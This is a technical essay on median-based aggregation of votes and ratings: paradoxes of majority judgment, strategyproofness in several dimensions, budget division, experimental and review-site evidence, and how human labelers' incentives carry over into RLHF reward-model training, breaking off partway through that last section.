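Majority rule elects B, and majority judgment elects A. This is a good reason not to treat majority preference as decisive, but it doesn't justify the result for the five voters, where neither candidate's grades dominate the other's. There, B has the better middle grade, while A has better grades both above and below it. A also has the higher mean, 5.8 to 4.4, and only the median gives the result the single dissenter wanted.

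The no-show paradox occurs when a voter gets a worse result by voting than by staying away. Suppose four people give A grades of 2, 5, 5 and 9, and B grades of 2, 4, 7 and 9. If the median is the lower of the two middle grades, A wins by 5 to 4. A fifth voter, who prefers A, then gives A a 10 and B a 9. Each high grade moves the median up one place in that candidate's list, which leaves A's median at 5 but raises B's from 4 to 7, so B wins.

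Under majority judgment, the winner can also change when groups merge, even if both groups chose the same one. Gaertner (2015), in *Wickedness in social choice*, gives an example with letter grades, written here as numbers from 1 to 6. In the first group of three voters, X gets 1, 2 and 2, and Y gets 2, 3 and 3. In the second group of four, X gets 4, 5, 5 and 5, and Y gets 3, 6, 6 and 6. Y wins in both groups, but when all seven vote together, X wins with a median of 4 to Y's 3. If two groups give a single item the same median, the merged group does too, but two groups can agree on which item has the higher median and still get the opposite result when they merge.

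Balinski and Laraki (2020), in *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting*, answer that the no-show paradox is possible in theory but practically impossible, and they prove that it can't occur with three grades. Laraki adds that critics can't reasonably ask for a method that always elects a Condorcet winner and also avoids the paradox, because Moulin proved in 1988 that no such method exists. This seems decisive against anyone who wants both. The claim that the paradox is practically impossible is more plausible for a national election than for a jury of five, where one extra judge can easily move a median by a whole grade.

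Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, checked 17 voting methods against 14 paradoxes. Majority judgment allows ten of them, more than any other method, while plurality voting allows six. Felsenthal warns that the count may be meaningless or even misleading, because some paradoxes are special cases of others and some are much worse. But he considers a few bad enough to rule a method out, and majority judgment allows two of those. It can reject a candidate whom a majority ranks first and elect one whom a majority ranks last. Both happen in the example with five voters.

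Choosing the candidate with the highest mean has the same two faults. It allows seven of the 14 paradoxes. Majority judgment allows those seven plus the no-show paradox, a close variant of it, and the contradiction between groups. These last three can't happen when scores are added up, because a voter who prefers A always adds more to A's total than to B's. Laraki accepts that adding up points avoids the no-show paradox but rejects it as the most manipulable method, and Felsenthal writes that it tempts voters to be insincere considerably more than some other methods do. Someone choosing between the two methods has to decide whether exaggeration or these three paradoxes are the bigger danger. For a small jury with a stake in the result, I expect exaggeration to be the more common problem.

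Another objection is that voters may mean different things by the same grade. Laraki replies that two voters who grade a candidate Excellent have more in common than two who rank a candidate first, since one of the latter may think their first choice is mediocre. Balinski and Laraki accept that their method needs a shared scale, and prove that without one, Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to grades too. A voter who gives his favourite a 10 and its rival a 0 to influence the ranking isn't using the shared scale, even if he understands it.

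## Ratings with several dimensions

Many panels rate each item on several scales. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl rate a medicine from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and for safety. Anna's rating is (9, 9), Ben's is (8, 3) and Carl's is (3, 4), with helpfulness first. The simplest way to combine these ratings is the *coordinate-wise median*, which takes the median separately in each dimension. The median of 9, 8 and 3 is 8, and the median of 9, 3 and 4 is 4, so the medicine scores (8, 4).

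Given the other two ratings, Anna can obtain any combination of a helpfulness score from 3 to 8 and a safety score from 3 to 4. If she reports her ideal scores, she gets the attainable score closest to her ideal in each dimension. Whether this is the best she can do depends on how the two scores interact in her preferences.

### When the dimensions don't interact

A rater has a *separable* preference if the way he orders the scores in each dimension never depends on the scores in the others. If he prefers a helpfulness score of 6 to one of 8 when safety is 9, he also prefers it when safety is 2. Border and Jordan studied separable preferences that also get steadily worse along any straight line away from the rater's ideal combination of scores, in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters* (working paper 1981, journal version 1983). A rater with such a preference has a single-peaked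 preference in each dimension, and the peak stays at the same score whatever the other scores are.

*Generalized median voter schemes and committees* (Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, 1993) uses a weaker condition. A rater's ideal score in each dimension still can't depend on the scores in the others, but how he compares scores on opposite sides of that ideal can. If his ideal helpfulness score is 6, he may prefer 8 to 5 for a safe medicine and 5 to 8 for a dangerous one. The median remains strategyproof, because whenever he could make the median either 5 or 8, he could also make it 6.

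Under either condition, a rater can't gain by rating dishonestly. In each dimension, the honest result lies between his ideal and any other score he could bring about, or equals one of them. Any other result he could bring about is therefore on the same side of his ideal in every dimension and at least as far from it, so he likes it no better.

Border and Jordan proved that, for separable preferences, a strategyproof rule that adopts any ideal shared by all the raters must set each score using only the ratings in that score's dimension. Such a rule cannot, for example, use the safety ratings to limit the helpfulness score. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti showed that, under their condition, every strategyproof rule that can produce every outcome belongs to the multidimensional version of Moulin's family.

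Adding a second dimension removes the median's protection against raters who coordinate their reports. Suppose three raters' ideal scores for helpfulness and safety are (8, 2), (2, 8) and (5, 5), so the medians are (5, 5). The first rater minds an error in helpfulness three times as much as an equal error in safety, and the second minds an error in safety three times as much as one in helpfulness. If the first agrees to report 8 for safety and the second agrees to report 8 for helpfulness, the result is (8, 8). For each of them, the total error falls from 12 to 6 when errors in the dimension they care about more are given triple weight.

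### When the dimensions interact

Suppose Anna expects doctors to prescribe a medicine more widely if it has a high helpfulness score, so she accepts a high helpfulness score only if the safety score is high too. Her penalty is two points for every point by which the safety score differs from 9, plus one for every point by which the helpfulness and safety scores differ. Her ideal is (9, 9), which has no penalty.

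| Safety ratings from Ben and Carl | Anna's report | Result | Her penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | (9, 9), honest | (8, 4) | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| 3 and 4 | (4, 9) | (4, 4) | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| 8 and 10 | (9, 9), honest | (8, 9) | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 8 and 10 | (4, 9) | (4, 9) | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With the original ratings, she gains by reporting a helpfulness of 4. If Ben and Carl had thought the medicine safe, the same report would have left her four points worse off. She has no dominant strategy, because her best helpfulness rating depends on the safety score, which she has to guess.

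Her preference is still single-peaked in each dimension on its own. With safety fixed at 4, she prefers a helpfulness of 4 and likes other scores less the further they are from it. The only problem is that this peak moves when the safety score changes.

A different rule wouldn't solve this. Border and Jordan considered *quadratic* preferences, where the penalty is a weighted sum of squared errors plus terms that link the dimensions. If raters may have any such preferences, every strategyproof rule that respects unanimity has a dictator, even if the links are restricted to be arbitrarily weak.

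Suppose Anna alone sets the helpfulness score and Ben alone sets the safety score. The helpfulness score Anna wants depends on the safety score, so a strategyproof rule has to adjust the helpfulness score to suit her whenever Ben changes his safety report. Ben's safety report then affects the helpfulness score too. He also cares about that score, so he has a reason to misstate his opinion on safety.

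### The choice of axes

Organisers can sometimes remove an interaction by changing what the panel rates. Anna's penalty depends on the safety score and on the gap between helpfulness and safety, and these two don't interact. If the panel rates safety and the gap instead, her honest report is a safety of 9 and a gap of 0. Ben's gap is 5 and Carl's is −1, so the medians are a safety of 4 and a gap of 0. This gives (4, 4), which Anna previously had to lie to get.

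The new questions help only if they suit every rater. If Ben cares about helpfulness and safety separately, asking about the gap introduces an interaction into his preferences. The combined result can also fall outside the scale, since a median safety of 9 and a median gap of 5 would give a helpfulness score of 14. Border and Jordan note that any single quadratic preference becomes separable under a suitable change of axes. They leave open whether their impossibility result arises because raters differ in the axes they need, or because each rater's axes can also vary.

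The same three ratings can give different coordinate-wise medians on different axes. Suppose raters only want the result to be as close as possible to their own rating in straight-line distance. For them, no set of axes is more natural than another, and their preferences are separable whether the organisers use helpfulness and safety or turn the axes by 45 degrees and use the sum and the difference. The sums are 18, 11 and 7, and the differences are 0, 5 and −1. The medians are 11 and 0, which give a result of (5.5, 5.5). Both rules are strategyproof for these raters, but the medicine is rated helpful and rather unsafe under the first rule and in the middle on both scores under the second.

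For such raters, Border and Jordan found strategyproof rules that cannot be split into separate scores, however the axes are chosen, but their example treats the raters unequally.

### Results that nobody would accept

The coordinate-wise median can take its scores from different raters, so the result may not resemble anyone's opinion. Suppose three raters give (1, 5), (5, 1) and (9, 9), and each would accept only a result within three points of their own rating on both scales. The median is (5, 5), which is four points from each rating on at least one scale, so none of them would accept it.

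In two dimensions, the coordinate-wise median of an odd panel stays inside the polygon formed by the ratings. More than half of the raters are at or below each median, so at least one rater is at or below both, and the same holds for the other three combinations of above and below. With three dimensions, these majorities may have no rater in common. If three raters give (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), the median is (0, 0, 0), which rates the item as worthless in every respect even though each rater thinks it is excellent in one. If each rater wants the published scores to be as close as possible to their own in straight-line distance, all three would prefer 3.3 on every scale to this result.

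### The geometric median

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the ratings. In one dimension, it is the ordinary median. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the point where the raters' pulls balance if each rater pulls towards his own rating with the same force, however far away that rating is.

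For Anna, Ben and Carl, the geometric median is about (7.0, 4.4). Rotating the axes doesn't change which point it picks, but stretching one scale can. It always lies within the smallest convex shape that contains all the ratings, and in the example with three excellent qualities it gives 3.3 on each scale. A minority of raters can't move it arbitrarily far, which is why machine-learning researchers use it to combine data from users who may be malicious.

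A rater can't shift the geometric median by moving his rating directly away from it, as Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020) point out in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location in two dimensions*. But he can still influence the median by reporting a rating that lies in a different direction from it.

Suppose Anna now wants the result to be as close as possible to (9, 9). If she reports honestly, the result is 5.01 points away. If she reports (8.2, 9), her pull points more towards safety, and the result moves to about (6.6, 4.6), which is 4.97 points away. She gives up a little helpfulness for a little more safety, where the honest result was further from her ideal.

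She gains less than 1 per cent, but in other cases a rater can gain more by lying. In an example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, one of three raters is so far away that his pull always points in practically the same direction. If another rater is honest, the result can then be almost 1.15 times as far from her ideal as it would be if she told the best lie.

They measure the incentive to lie by a number *α*, for which

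distance after honesty ≤ (1 + *α*) × distance after the best lie

If *α* is 0, lying never helps. El-Mhamdi and colleagues first prove that no finite *α* limits the gain from lying for every panel, even if the ratings don't all lie on one line. The proof uses ratings that lie almost on a line. In a large panel of this kind, the results that one rater can bring about form a very flat ellipse, and an honest rating may lead to a point on it far from the one nearest her ideal. She can gain a lot by lying only if her ideal is in a very precise place, so the researchers think that strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice.

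Their second theorem gives a bound for large panels. It assumes at least five dimensions and raters whose reports come independently from the same smooth distribution. With enough raters, the bound holds with a probability as close to one as desired, up to an arbitrarily small error. The value of *α* depends on how sharply the average distance to the ratings curves upwards around the geometric median. If it curves equally in all directions, *α* is 0. If the sharpest curvature is Λ times the gentlest, then

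(1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 ≤ *α* ≤ Λ − 1

For Λ = 4, this puts *α* between 0.25 and 3. At 0.25, an honest rater would end up at most 25% farther from their preferred result than if they had misreported, which is a useful guarantee. At 3, they could end up four times as far, which is too weak to be much use.

The curvature is most uneven when the raters are polarised along one dimension and agree on the others. El-Mhamdi and colleagues simulated a vote in two dimensions in which colluding liars cast 1 per cent of the votes. The liars gained more as the honest ratings became more stretched along one dimension. A rater gains most by reporting something closer to the line along which the others disagree. If everyone does this, the reports move closer to that line and the incentive grows, until the panel is in effect voting on a single dimension.

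The incentive is stronger if raters also care most about the polarised dimension. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest rescaling the dimensions before computing the geometric median, so that pulls along the polarised dimension count for less. For a given kind of preference, the right rescaling would make lying pointless in a large panel. They leave open whether such a rescaling always exists and how to find it.

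### Scores that must add up to 100

Some panels' scores have to satisfy a constraint across dimensions. If the constraint is on the order of the scores, the medians satisfy it too. For example, if no rater gives the medicine a higher score for helpfulness than for safety, the median for helpfulness can't be higher than the median for safety. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges*, showed that for a large class of constraints, the strategyproof rules are still versions of the median, provided they meet an extra condition that keeps the result within the permitted range.

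A fixed total is harder. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl also have to divide a city's budget between parks, roads and schools, in percentages:

| | Parks | Roads | Schools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Ben | 20 | 70 | 10 | 100 |
| Carl | 30 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Medians | 30 | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| Medians rescaled to 100 | 42.9 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 100 |
| Medians if Anna reports 80, 10, 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
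| The same, rescaled to 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

The medians leave 30 per cent of the budget unspent. Multiplying them all by the same factor would fix this, but Anna could then get exactly the division she wants by exaggerating. Her lower figures for roads and schools reduce the total of the medians, and the rescaling adds most of the difference to parks.

*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to make the medians total 100 while keeping honesty a best reply. For *n* raters, it adds *n* + 1 ballots to the proposals in each category. These are like the fixed ballots in Moulin's theorem, but they all rise from 0 to 100 on a schedule that the organisers choose in advance, and their positions are the same in every category. At each moment, the rule takes the median of the proposals and ballots in each category. The total of these medians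 rises without jumps from 0 to 100 times the number of categories, so at some moment it is exactly 100. The medians at that moment are the budget.

In one version, the ballots rise one at a time. In the example, once two of the four have reached 100, the medians are the plain medians of 30, 20 and 20. As the third ballot rises, the medians rise with it, until at 33.3 it is the median in all three categories and each gets a third of the budget. If Anna reports 80, 10 and 10, the third ballot still stops at 33.3 and the result doesn't change.

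Raters can't gain by influencing the stopping point, even though it depends on their proposals. If a rater proposes something other than her ideal while the ballots stay fixed, each median either stays where it was or moves away from her ideal. The ballots then have to shift to bring the total back to 100, which may move some medians back towards her ideal. But the total movement in this second step is no larger than in the first, so it can at most cancel the movement away from her ideal.

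This argument covers only raters who want the smallest total absolute error, with every category counting equally. It fails for raters who want the smallest straight-line distance from their ideal. One version uses evenly spaced added ballots that run from 0 up to a rising maximum. If one rater's ideal is (10, 70, 20) and she reports it truthfully while another reports (0, 50, 50), the added ballots stop at 0, 40 and 80 and the result is (10, 50, 40). If she reports (20, 60, 20) instead, they stop at 0, 30 and 60 and the result is (20, 50, 30). Misreporting leaves her total error at 40 but reduces the straight-line distance from 28.3 to 24.5.

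The choice of schedule also matters for minorities. If a bare majority wants to spend everything on one project, the version with one ballot moving at a time gives that project the whole budget. Evenly spaced ballots give a proportional result, as in one dimension, but not always an efficient one. Freeman and colleagues proved that no schedule guarantees both properties.

*Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) constructs other strategyproof rules for these preferences. It also proves a limit on how closely any such rule can follow the mean if it treats voters alike, treats categories alike and changes continuously with the proposals. With three categories, every such rule has some set of proposals for which its result differs from the mean by a third of the budget in one category and by two-thirds in total.

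## What experiments and rating data show

In theory, raters who want the score to be close to their own opinion should exaggerate under the mean but have no reason to do so under the median. To test this, researchers need to know what score each rater wants, which they don't know on a real panel. In laboratory experiments, they instead assign each participant an ideal result and pay them more the closer the group's result is to it. They can then count how many participants report their assigned ideal.

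Because such payoffs make participants' preferences single-peaked, the experiments can test whether people understand a rule's incentives, but not whether wine judges or hotel guests have single-peaked preferences.

### Votes in the laboratory

In *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (2019), Louis, Núñez and Xefteris tested the plain median on a single scale. They divided 135 students at the University of Cyprus equally between three rules: the mean, the median, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest votes. In each of about 80 rounds, groups of five voted on a whole number from 1 to 100, and each student earned 100 points minus the distance between the group's number and their own ideal number. The students knew one another's ideals. They could watch the votes come in and change their own votes until the round closed, at a random moment after about 20 seconds.

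Under the mean and the trimmed mean, most votes were at one end of the scale. Under the median, far fewer were, and the participants with the middle ideal voted almost exactly as the theory predicts. The table shows the average distance between the group's number and each of three benchmarks. The equilibrium here is a set of votes that no group of participants could profitably change together.

| Rule | Distance from the result of honest votes | Distance from the equilibrium result | Distance from the middle ideal |
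|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.45 | 4.63 | 16.95 |
| Trimmed mean | 9.41 | 6.30 | 13.26 |
| Median | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The three distances for the median are the same because honest voting and equilibrium both produce the middle ideal. The 2.30 is not significantly different from zero.

Dropping the extreme votes hardly discouraged exaggeration, and it made the results more extreme. Suppose the ideals are 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85 on a scale from 0 to 100. If everyone exaggerates, the votes are 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100. The mean is 40, close to the honest mean of 39, but the trimmed mean, which drops one 0 and one 100, is 33. Louis and colleagues conclude that organisers who want a moderate result may do best not to trim.

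Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, counted exact honest votes. In their experiment, 120 participants in Karlsruhe, mostly students, voted in groups of five on how to divide 100 units of money between three projects. Half of them used the mean and half used the medians rescaled to add up to 100. If *d* is the total absolute difference between the result and a participant's ideal, the payoff in each round was

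10 + 760/(4 + *d*)

A perfect result paid 200 points, worth two euros, and one that was 10 units away in total paid 64. Each group played five rounds in which members knew only their own ideals, then three in which they knew everyone's, and repeated this for three different sets of ideals.

Only 6 per cent of votes under the mean were honest. When participants knew only their own ideals, the share fell from 21 per cent in the first round to 2 per cent in the fifth, excluding one role in which honesty was the equilibrium strategy. More than a third of votes under the mean exactly matched the equilibrium that the researchers thought easiest to find, in which most participants give all the money to one project. Participants matched it less often when that meant choosing a project other than their favourite.

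Under the rescaled median, 19 per cent of votes were honest, three times as many as under the mean. This rule isn't strategyproof, as Anna's exaggeration in the budget example showed, but that hardly explains why so few votes were honest. In two of the four sets of ideals, everyone voting honestly was an equilibrium. In the other two, only one participant could gain by misreporting if the rest were honest. For example, a participant with an ideal of (20, 20, 60) could get exactly that by reporting (35, 35, 30), but nobody in this position found the profitable lie.

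Two earlier studies used a single scale. According to Puppe and Rollmann, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) also found strategic exaggeration under the mean. They report that Block (2014) compared the mean with the median and also found that many people misreport under the median when doing so makes no difference to the result.

People learn to exaggerate under the mean, often within a few rounds. They exaggerate much less under the median, but this doesn't mean most report their exact ideal.

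### Why people misreport when honesty is safe

Honest voting is only a weakly dominant strategy under the median, so a false report often does the voter no harm. Even under the rescaled median, 60 per cent of the votes in the Karlsruhe experiment were best replies to honest votes from the others, and most of these best replies were not honest. When everyone's ideals were known, participants whose vote decided the result cast honest votes 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the other participants.

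The other 40 per cent of votes would have lowered the voter's payoff if the rest of the group had been honest, so harmless lies don't explain all the misreporting. Some participants wrote in a questionnaire that they had misreported to irritate the others, a motive the payoffs didn't include. Others may not have understood the rule.

People also learn less from experience under the median. Under the mean, honest voters can see after each round that a more extreme vote would have given them a better result. Exaggerating under the median usually gives the same result as voting honestly, so people who exaggerate have no reason to stop. In Karlsruhe, honest voting under the rescaled median became less common over the rounds.

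Despite these misreports, participants in the Karlsruhe experiment earned more under the rescaled median, an average of 39 points per round against 33 under the mean, even though the equilibria the researchers expected gave the same results under both rules.

### Obvious strategyproofness

Shengwu Li's *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017) proposes a way to separate rules that are easily seen to be strategyproof from those that need a proof. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, wherever a person might depart from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A rule is *obviously strategyproof* if everyone has such a strategy. A person can then see that honesty is best without working through what the others might do.

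The median fails this test. If a rater with an ideal of 7 honestly reports 7, the score could be 0, because the other four might all report 0. If he reports 10, the score could be 7, because the others might all report 7. So the worst result of honesty is worse than the best result of lying. The lie doesn't help him in either case, but to see this he has to compare his two possible reports against the same set of ratings from the others. The median passes Arribillaga and Bonifacio's test for obvious manipulations, which is more lenient because it compares best results with best and worst with worst.

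Collecting the ratings in stages can make some rules obviously strategyproof. Suppose the score is the lowest rating, and the chair counts up from 0 until somebody raises a hand. When the count reaches 5, a rater who wants 7 can stop it there or wait. If he waits until 7, the score will be between 5 and 7, so even the worst result of waiting is as good as stopping.

When an odd panel of three or more raters uses the median, the first rater to face a real choice is outnumbered by the others, who can still bring about any score. Under any procedure, honesty could therefore lead to that rater's worst score and a lie to his best, depending on what the others do.

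In *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, Sophie Bade and Yannai Gonczarowski showed that when preferences are single-peaked, the obviously strategyproof rules that respect unanimity are "dictatorships with safeguards against extremism". One person chooses the outcome, and the others can only stop it from being too extreme.

Organisers who want to use a median have to explain it. Li found in auction experiments that people were much more likely to follow their dominant strategy when the format made that strategy obvious, so the explanation may matter as much as the rule. "We take the middle rating" is accurate but gives raters no guidance on how to rate. It might help to add, "The other ratings determine a range of possible scores, and the final score will be whichever is closest to your rating."

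The organisers could also show a rater his attainable interval. If a rater who wants a 7 knows that he can only get a score from 4 to 5, he can easily see that reporting 7 gives him the best available score. But this only works for the last person to rate, and it helps a rater with two peaks find a profitable lie. For most panels, I would keep the ratings secret and rely on the explanation.

### Judges who care about their reputation

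In *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) studied a change in how judges' scores are combined in freeski halfpipe, an Olympic event. Judges score each run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, the result was the mean of five judges' scores. Since then there have usually been six judges, and the organisers drop the highest and lowest scores before averaging.

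The researchers didn't know the judges' honest opinions, so they measured favouritism by comparing the scores from judges of the skier's own country with those from the other judges of the same run. They also allowed for some judges being stricter than others. Across 29,383 scores, judges favoured their compatriots by 0.365 points before the change and by 0.125 points after it, and the second figure is not significantly different from zero.

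The drop of 0.240 points (standard error 0.168) is suggestive, but it isn't significant either. In the men's finals, the bias fell significantly, from 0.64 points to 0.11, but in the women's finals it stayed at about 0.47. The panel's size also changed, although Krumer and colleagues calculate that this could have reduced the bias by at most 20 per cent. From the 2019/20 season, an automatic alert also warned of large gaps between judges' scores. Snowboard halfpipe has always dropped the extreme scores, so comparing the results with it might help to separate the effect of the rule from that of other changes.

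A judge can still gain by exaggerating under the trimmed mean, as the rater at 7 did, though he may gain less than under the ordinary mean. Suppose five judges give a run 80, 82, 84, 86 and 88, and the sixth thinks it deserves 83 but wants to help the skier. Reporting 100 instead raises the ordinary mean by 2.8 points and the trimmed mean by 1.25, so a judge who cared only about the skier's score would report 100 under either rule.

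Real judges exaggerated far less than this, by about a third of a point even under the ordinary mean. A head judge oversees their scores, and those who often differ widely from their colleagues may risk future appointments. The published results also show which scores the organisers dropped, and judges may not want theirs to be among them. If so, they care about more than the final score, and the theory covers only some of their incentives. Laboratory participants, who had no reputation to protect, exaggerated much more often.

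### Hotel reviews

Garcin, Faltings and Jurca (2009), in *Aggregating Reputation Feedback*, compared the mean, median and mode, which is the most common rating, using about 66,000 hotel reviews from a travel site. The reviews covered up to 100 hotels in each of four cities. For each city, the researchers ranked the hotels by each rule and recorded how far the average hotel moved when they changed the rule:

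| City | Mean to median | Mean to mode | Median to mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 7.8 places | 9.9 places | 10.2 places |
| Las Vegas | 13.5 places | 15.1 places | 16.1 places |
| New York | 11.5 places | 17.0 places | 16.9 places |
| Sydney | 9.1 places | 11.4 places | 10.3 places |

The choice of rule therefore greatly affects which hotels a traveller sees first. But these differences are in rank, not in stars, and some of them probably come from how the researchers broke ties. Guests gave whole numbers from 1 to 5, so a median could take only five values. In a city with 100 hotels, an average of at least 20 hotels shared each median that occurred. The researchers put tied hotels with more reviews first, so the number of reviews determined much of the ranking by median.

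They also tested robustness by adding five-star ratings to a hotel until its rank changed. *Reporting Incentives and Biases in Online Review Forums* (Jurca, Garcin and colleagues, 2010) repeats these results and gives averages across the four cities. Changing a hotel's rank took an average of 4.6 extra ratings under the mean, 14.7 under the mode and 19.3 under the median. The median ranking is therefore harder to disturb, though the tie-break again contributes. The two papers use the same tables, so they aren't independent tests.

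Garcin and colleagues measured informativeness by counting how often a hotel's rank was more than two places from its final position as reviews came in. The median did better than the mean in all four cities. In New York, for example, ranks were that far off 92 times per hotel under the median and 157 times under the mean. A mean that gave more weight to recent reviews did best in Las Vegas, and the mode did best in New York.

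In *Rating Aggregation in Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009), Garcin, Faltings and colleagues predicted which films each user would like from the ratings of similar users. When they used the mean, about 10 per cent of the recommended films were among those the user had rated highest. With the median, the figure was 31 per cent when they broke ties in favour of films with more ratings, and 23 per cent when they favoured less controversial films. The mean had a smaller average error, at 0.58 points against 0.63 for the median. These results concern accuracy and don't show whether users rated honestly.

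Garcin and colleagues rely on theory for strategyproofness, citing Moulin for the claim that only the median is strategyproof. That claim is too strong because Moulin's theorem covers a family of rules. They are right that the mode isn't strategyproof. If the ratings are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and ties go to the lower number, the rater who gave the 1 can change the mode from 3 to 2 by reporting 2 instead. They also suggest that manipulation causes much of the bias on review sites, but they can't test this with their data.

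One pattern in the reviews does look strategic. Jurca and colleagues found that guests gave lower ratings when the average of the earlier ratings was above 4 than when it was below 4. In Boston, guests gave an average of 3.0 when the earlier average was above 4 and 3.7 when it was below, and the other three cities showed smaller differences in the same direction. The paper gives two explanations, and the ratings fit both. Guests may exaggerate to correct a score they think is wrong, or good reviews may raise their hopes and leave them honestly disappointed.

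An extreme rating is equally hard to interpret. Jurca and colleagues cite evidence that Amazon ratings of books and CDs are mostly very good or very bad, while controlled experiments find mostly moderate opinions of the same items. People with moderate opinions may not bother to write reviews, so the published ratings could be extreme even if all of them are honest.

Researchers would need to know what the guests really thought of their stay to separate exaggeration from honest opinion. They would also need ratings from people who knew that the site used the median, because all the hotel reviews came from a site that ranked hotels by mean rating. Recalculating those scores with a median can't show how guests would have rated under one. A site could test this by publishing the mean for some users and the median for others, and telling each group which one it uses.

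### The shape of raters' preferences

None of these experiments and data sets measures how real raters compare possible final scores. The laboratory studies assign preferences to participants, and the hotel studies rely on assumptions about what raters prefer. Krumer and colleagues measure favouritism, but a judge who favours a compatriot may still have a single-peaked preference with a higher ideal score.

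In *How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes*, Behrens, Kistner and colleagues (2025) consider systems that summarise participants' views and show them the result. They hypothesise that some ways of combining views, including the median, may reward people for submitting extreme proposals, but they do not settle the question.

Researchers could easily test directly whether a rater's preference is single-peaked. On a scale from 0 to 10, they could ask him ten questions of the form "Would you rather the final score were 4 or 5?", one for each pair of neighbouring scores. If his preference is single-peaked, he chooses the higher score in every pair up to his ideal and the lower score in every pair after it. The grant panel member who would rather see a 0 than a 5 would break this pattern by preferring 4 to 5 but 9 to 8. Asking separately what the item deserves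 would show whether a rater's ideal score is also his honest rating, although a judge who wants to help a friend may not admit to the difference.

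## Median aggregation in human feedback for language models

Developers of language models collect ratings to change how the models behave. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people called labelers judge a model's outputs, for example by choosing the better of two answers to a question. Developers use these judgements to train a *reward model*, which predicts how people would score an output. They then adjust the language model's *policy*, the rule it uses to choose outputs, so that its answers get high predicted scores.

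Labelers can exaggerate just as raters on a film site can, so developers might want to use a median somewhere in the process. But the proof that a median removes the incentive to exaggerate assumes that each rater wants one score to be as close as possible to his ideal. A labeler's judgement passes through two rounds of training before it affects anything he might care about, and the proof's premises can fail at each stage.

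### How training combines the judgements

Training a reward model already combines the labelers' ratings, so developers don't have to calculate a mean or median for each answer. The choice of error measure determines which of the two the training approximates. Suppose five labelers rate an answer 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. If the model is flexible enough to fit each answer separately, minimising squared error gives a prediction of 5.4, the mean, and minimising absolute error gives 5, the median.

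Most developers use comparisons instead of ratings. According to Ge, Halpern and colleagues, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, they generally fit the reward function to pairwise comparisons by maximum likelihood, which means finding the rewards that make the labelers' choices most probable. The usual statistical model is named after Bradley, Terry and Luce. If a labeler's rewards for two answers are *r*(A) and *r*(B), he chooses A with probability

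P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If the rewards are equal, he chooses A half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, he chooses it 73 per cent of the time.

If three of five labelers choose A, the best-fitting difference in reward is 0.41, because the model then predicts a 60 per cent chance of choosing A. That 60 per cent is the mean of the five votes if a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0. The median vote is 1, the same as if all five had chosen A. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) also describes averaging labelers' feedback as the current practice.

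### From the reward model to the policy

When developers train the policy, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Under the standard form of this penalty, the best policy gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

(original probability of *y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If two answers were equally likely before training and their rewards differ by one point, a *β* of 0.5 makes the model give the higher-scoring answer 88 per cent of the time. Adding a point to every reward changes nothing, because only the differences matter.

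A labeler who cares what the model does has little reason to want the scores to match his opinions. Suppose he thinks answer A deserves a 7 and answer B a 6, and would always rather users got A. He wants the difference between their scores to be as large as possible, so his ideal scores are 10 for A and 0 for B, and under the median he has no reason to report anything else. A rater on a wine panel has the same motive if he wants one bottle to beat another, but in RLHF every labeler who cares about the outputs has it.

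Comparisons don't remove the incentive. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite earlier work showing that standard RLHF implicitly uses the *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how many comparisons it wins. Suppose three labelers prefer A to B and B to C, while two prefer B to A and A to C. Each labeler compares every pair. The two who like B best can make it win by claiming that C is better than A:

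| | Honest votes | Votes if the two misreport |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 |
| A against C | 5 to 0 | 3 to 2 |
| B against C | 5 to 0 | 5 to 0 |
| Total wins for A, B and C | 8, 7 and 0 | 6, 7 and 2 |

They gain by misjudging a pair that doesn't include their favourite. If developers took the median vote on each pair instead, A would still beat both rivals. But the median vote is the majority's choice, and majority choices can form a cycle. If one labeler ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No reward model that gives each answer a single score can reproduce these results.

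### Ratings that affect other answers

A reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged, so what it learns from one answer affects its scores for others. This gives labelers another reason to misreport, even if the training method takes a median.

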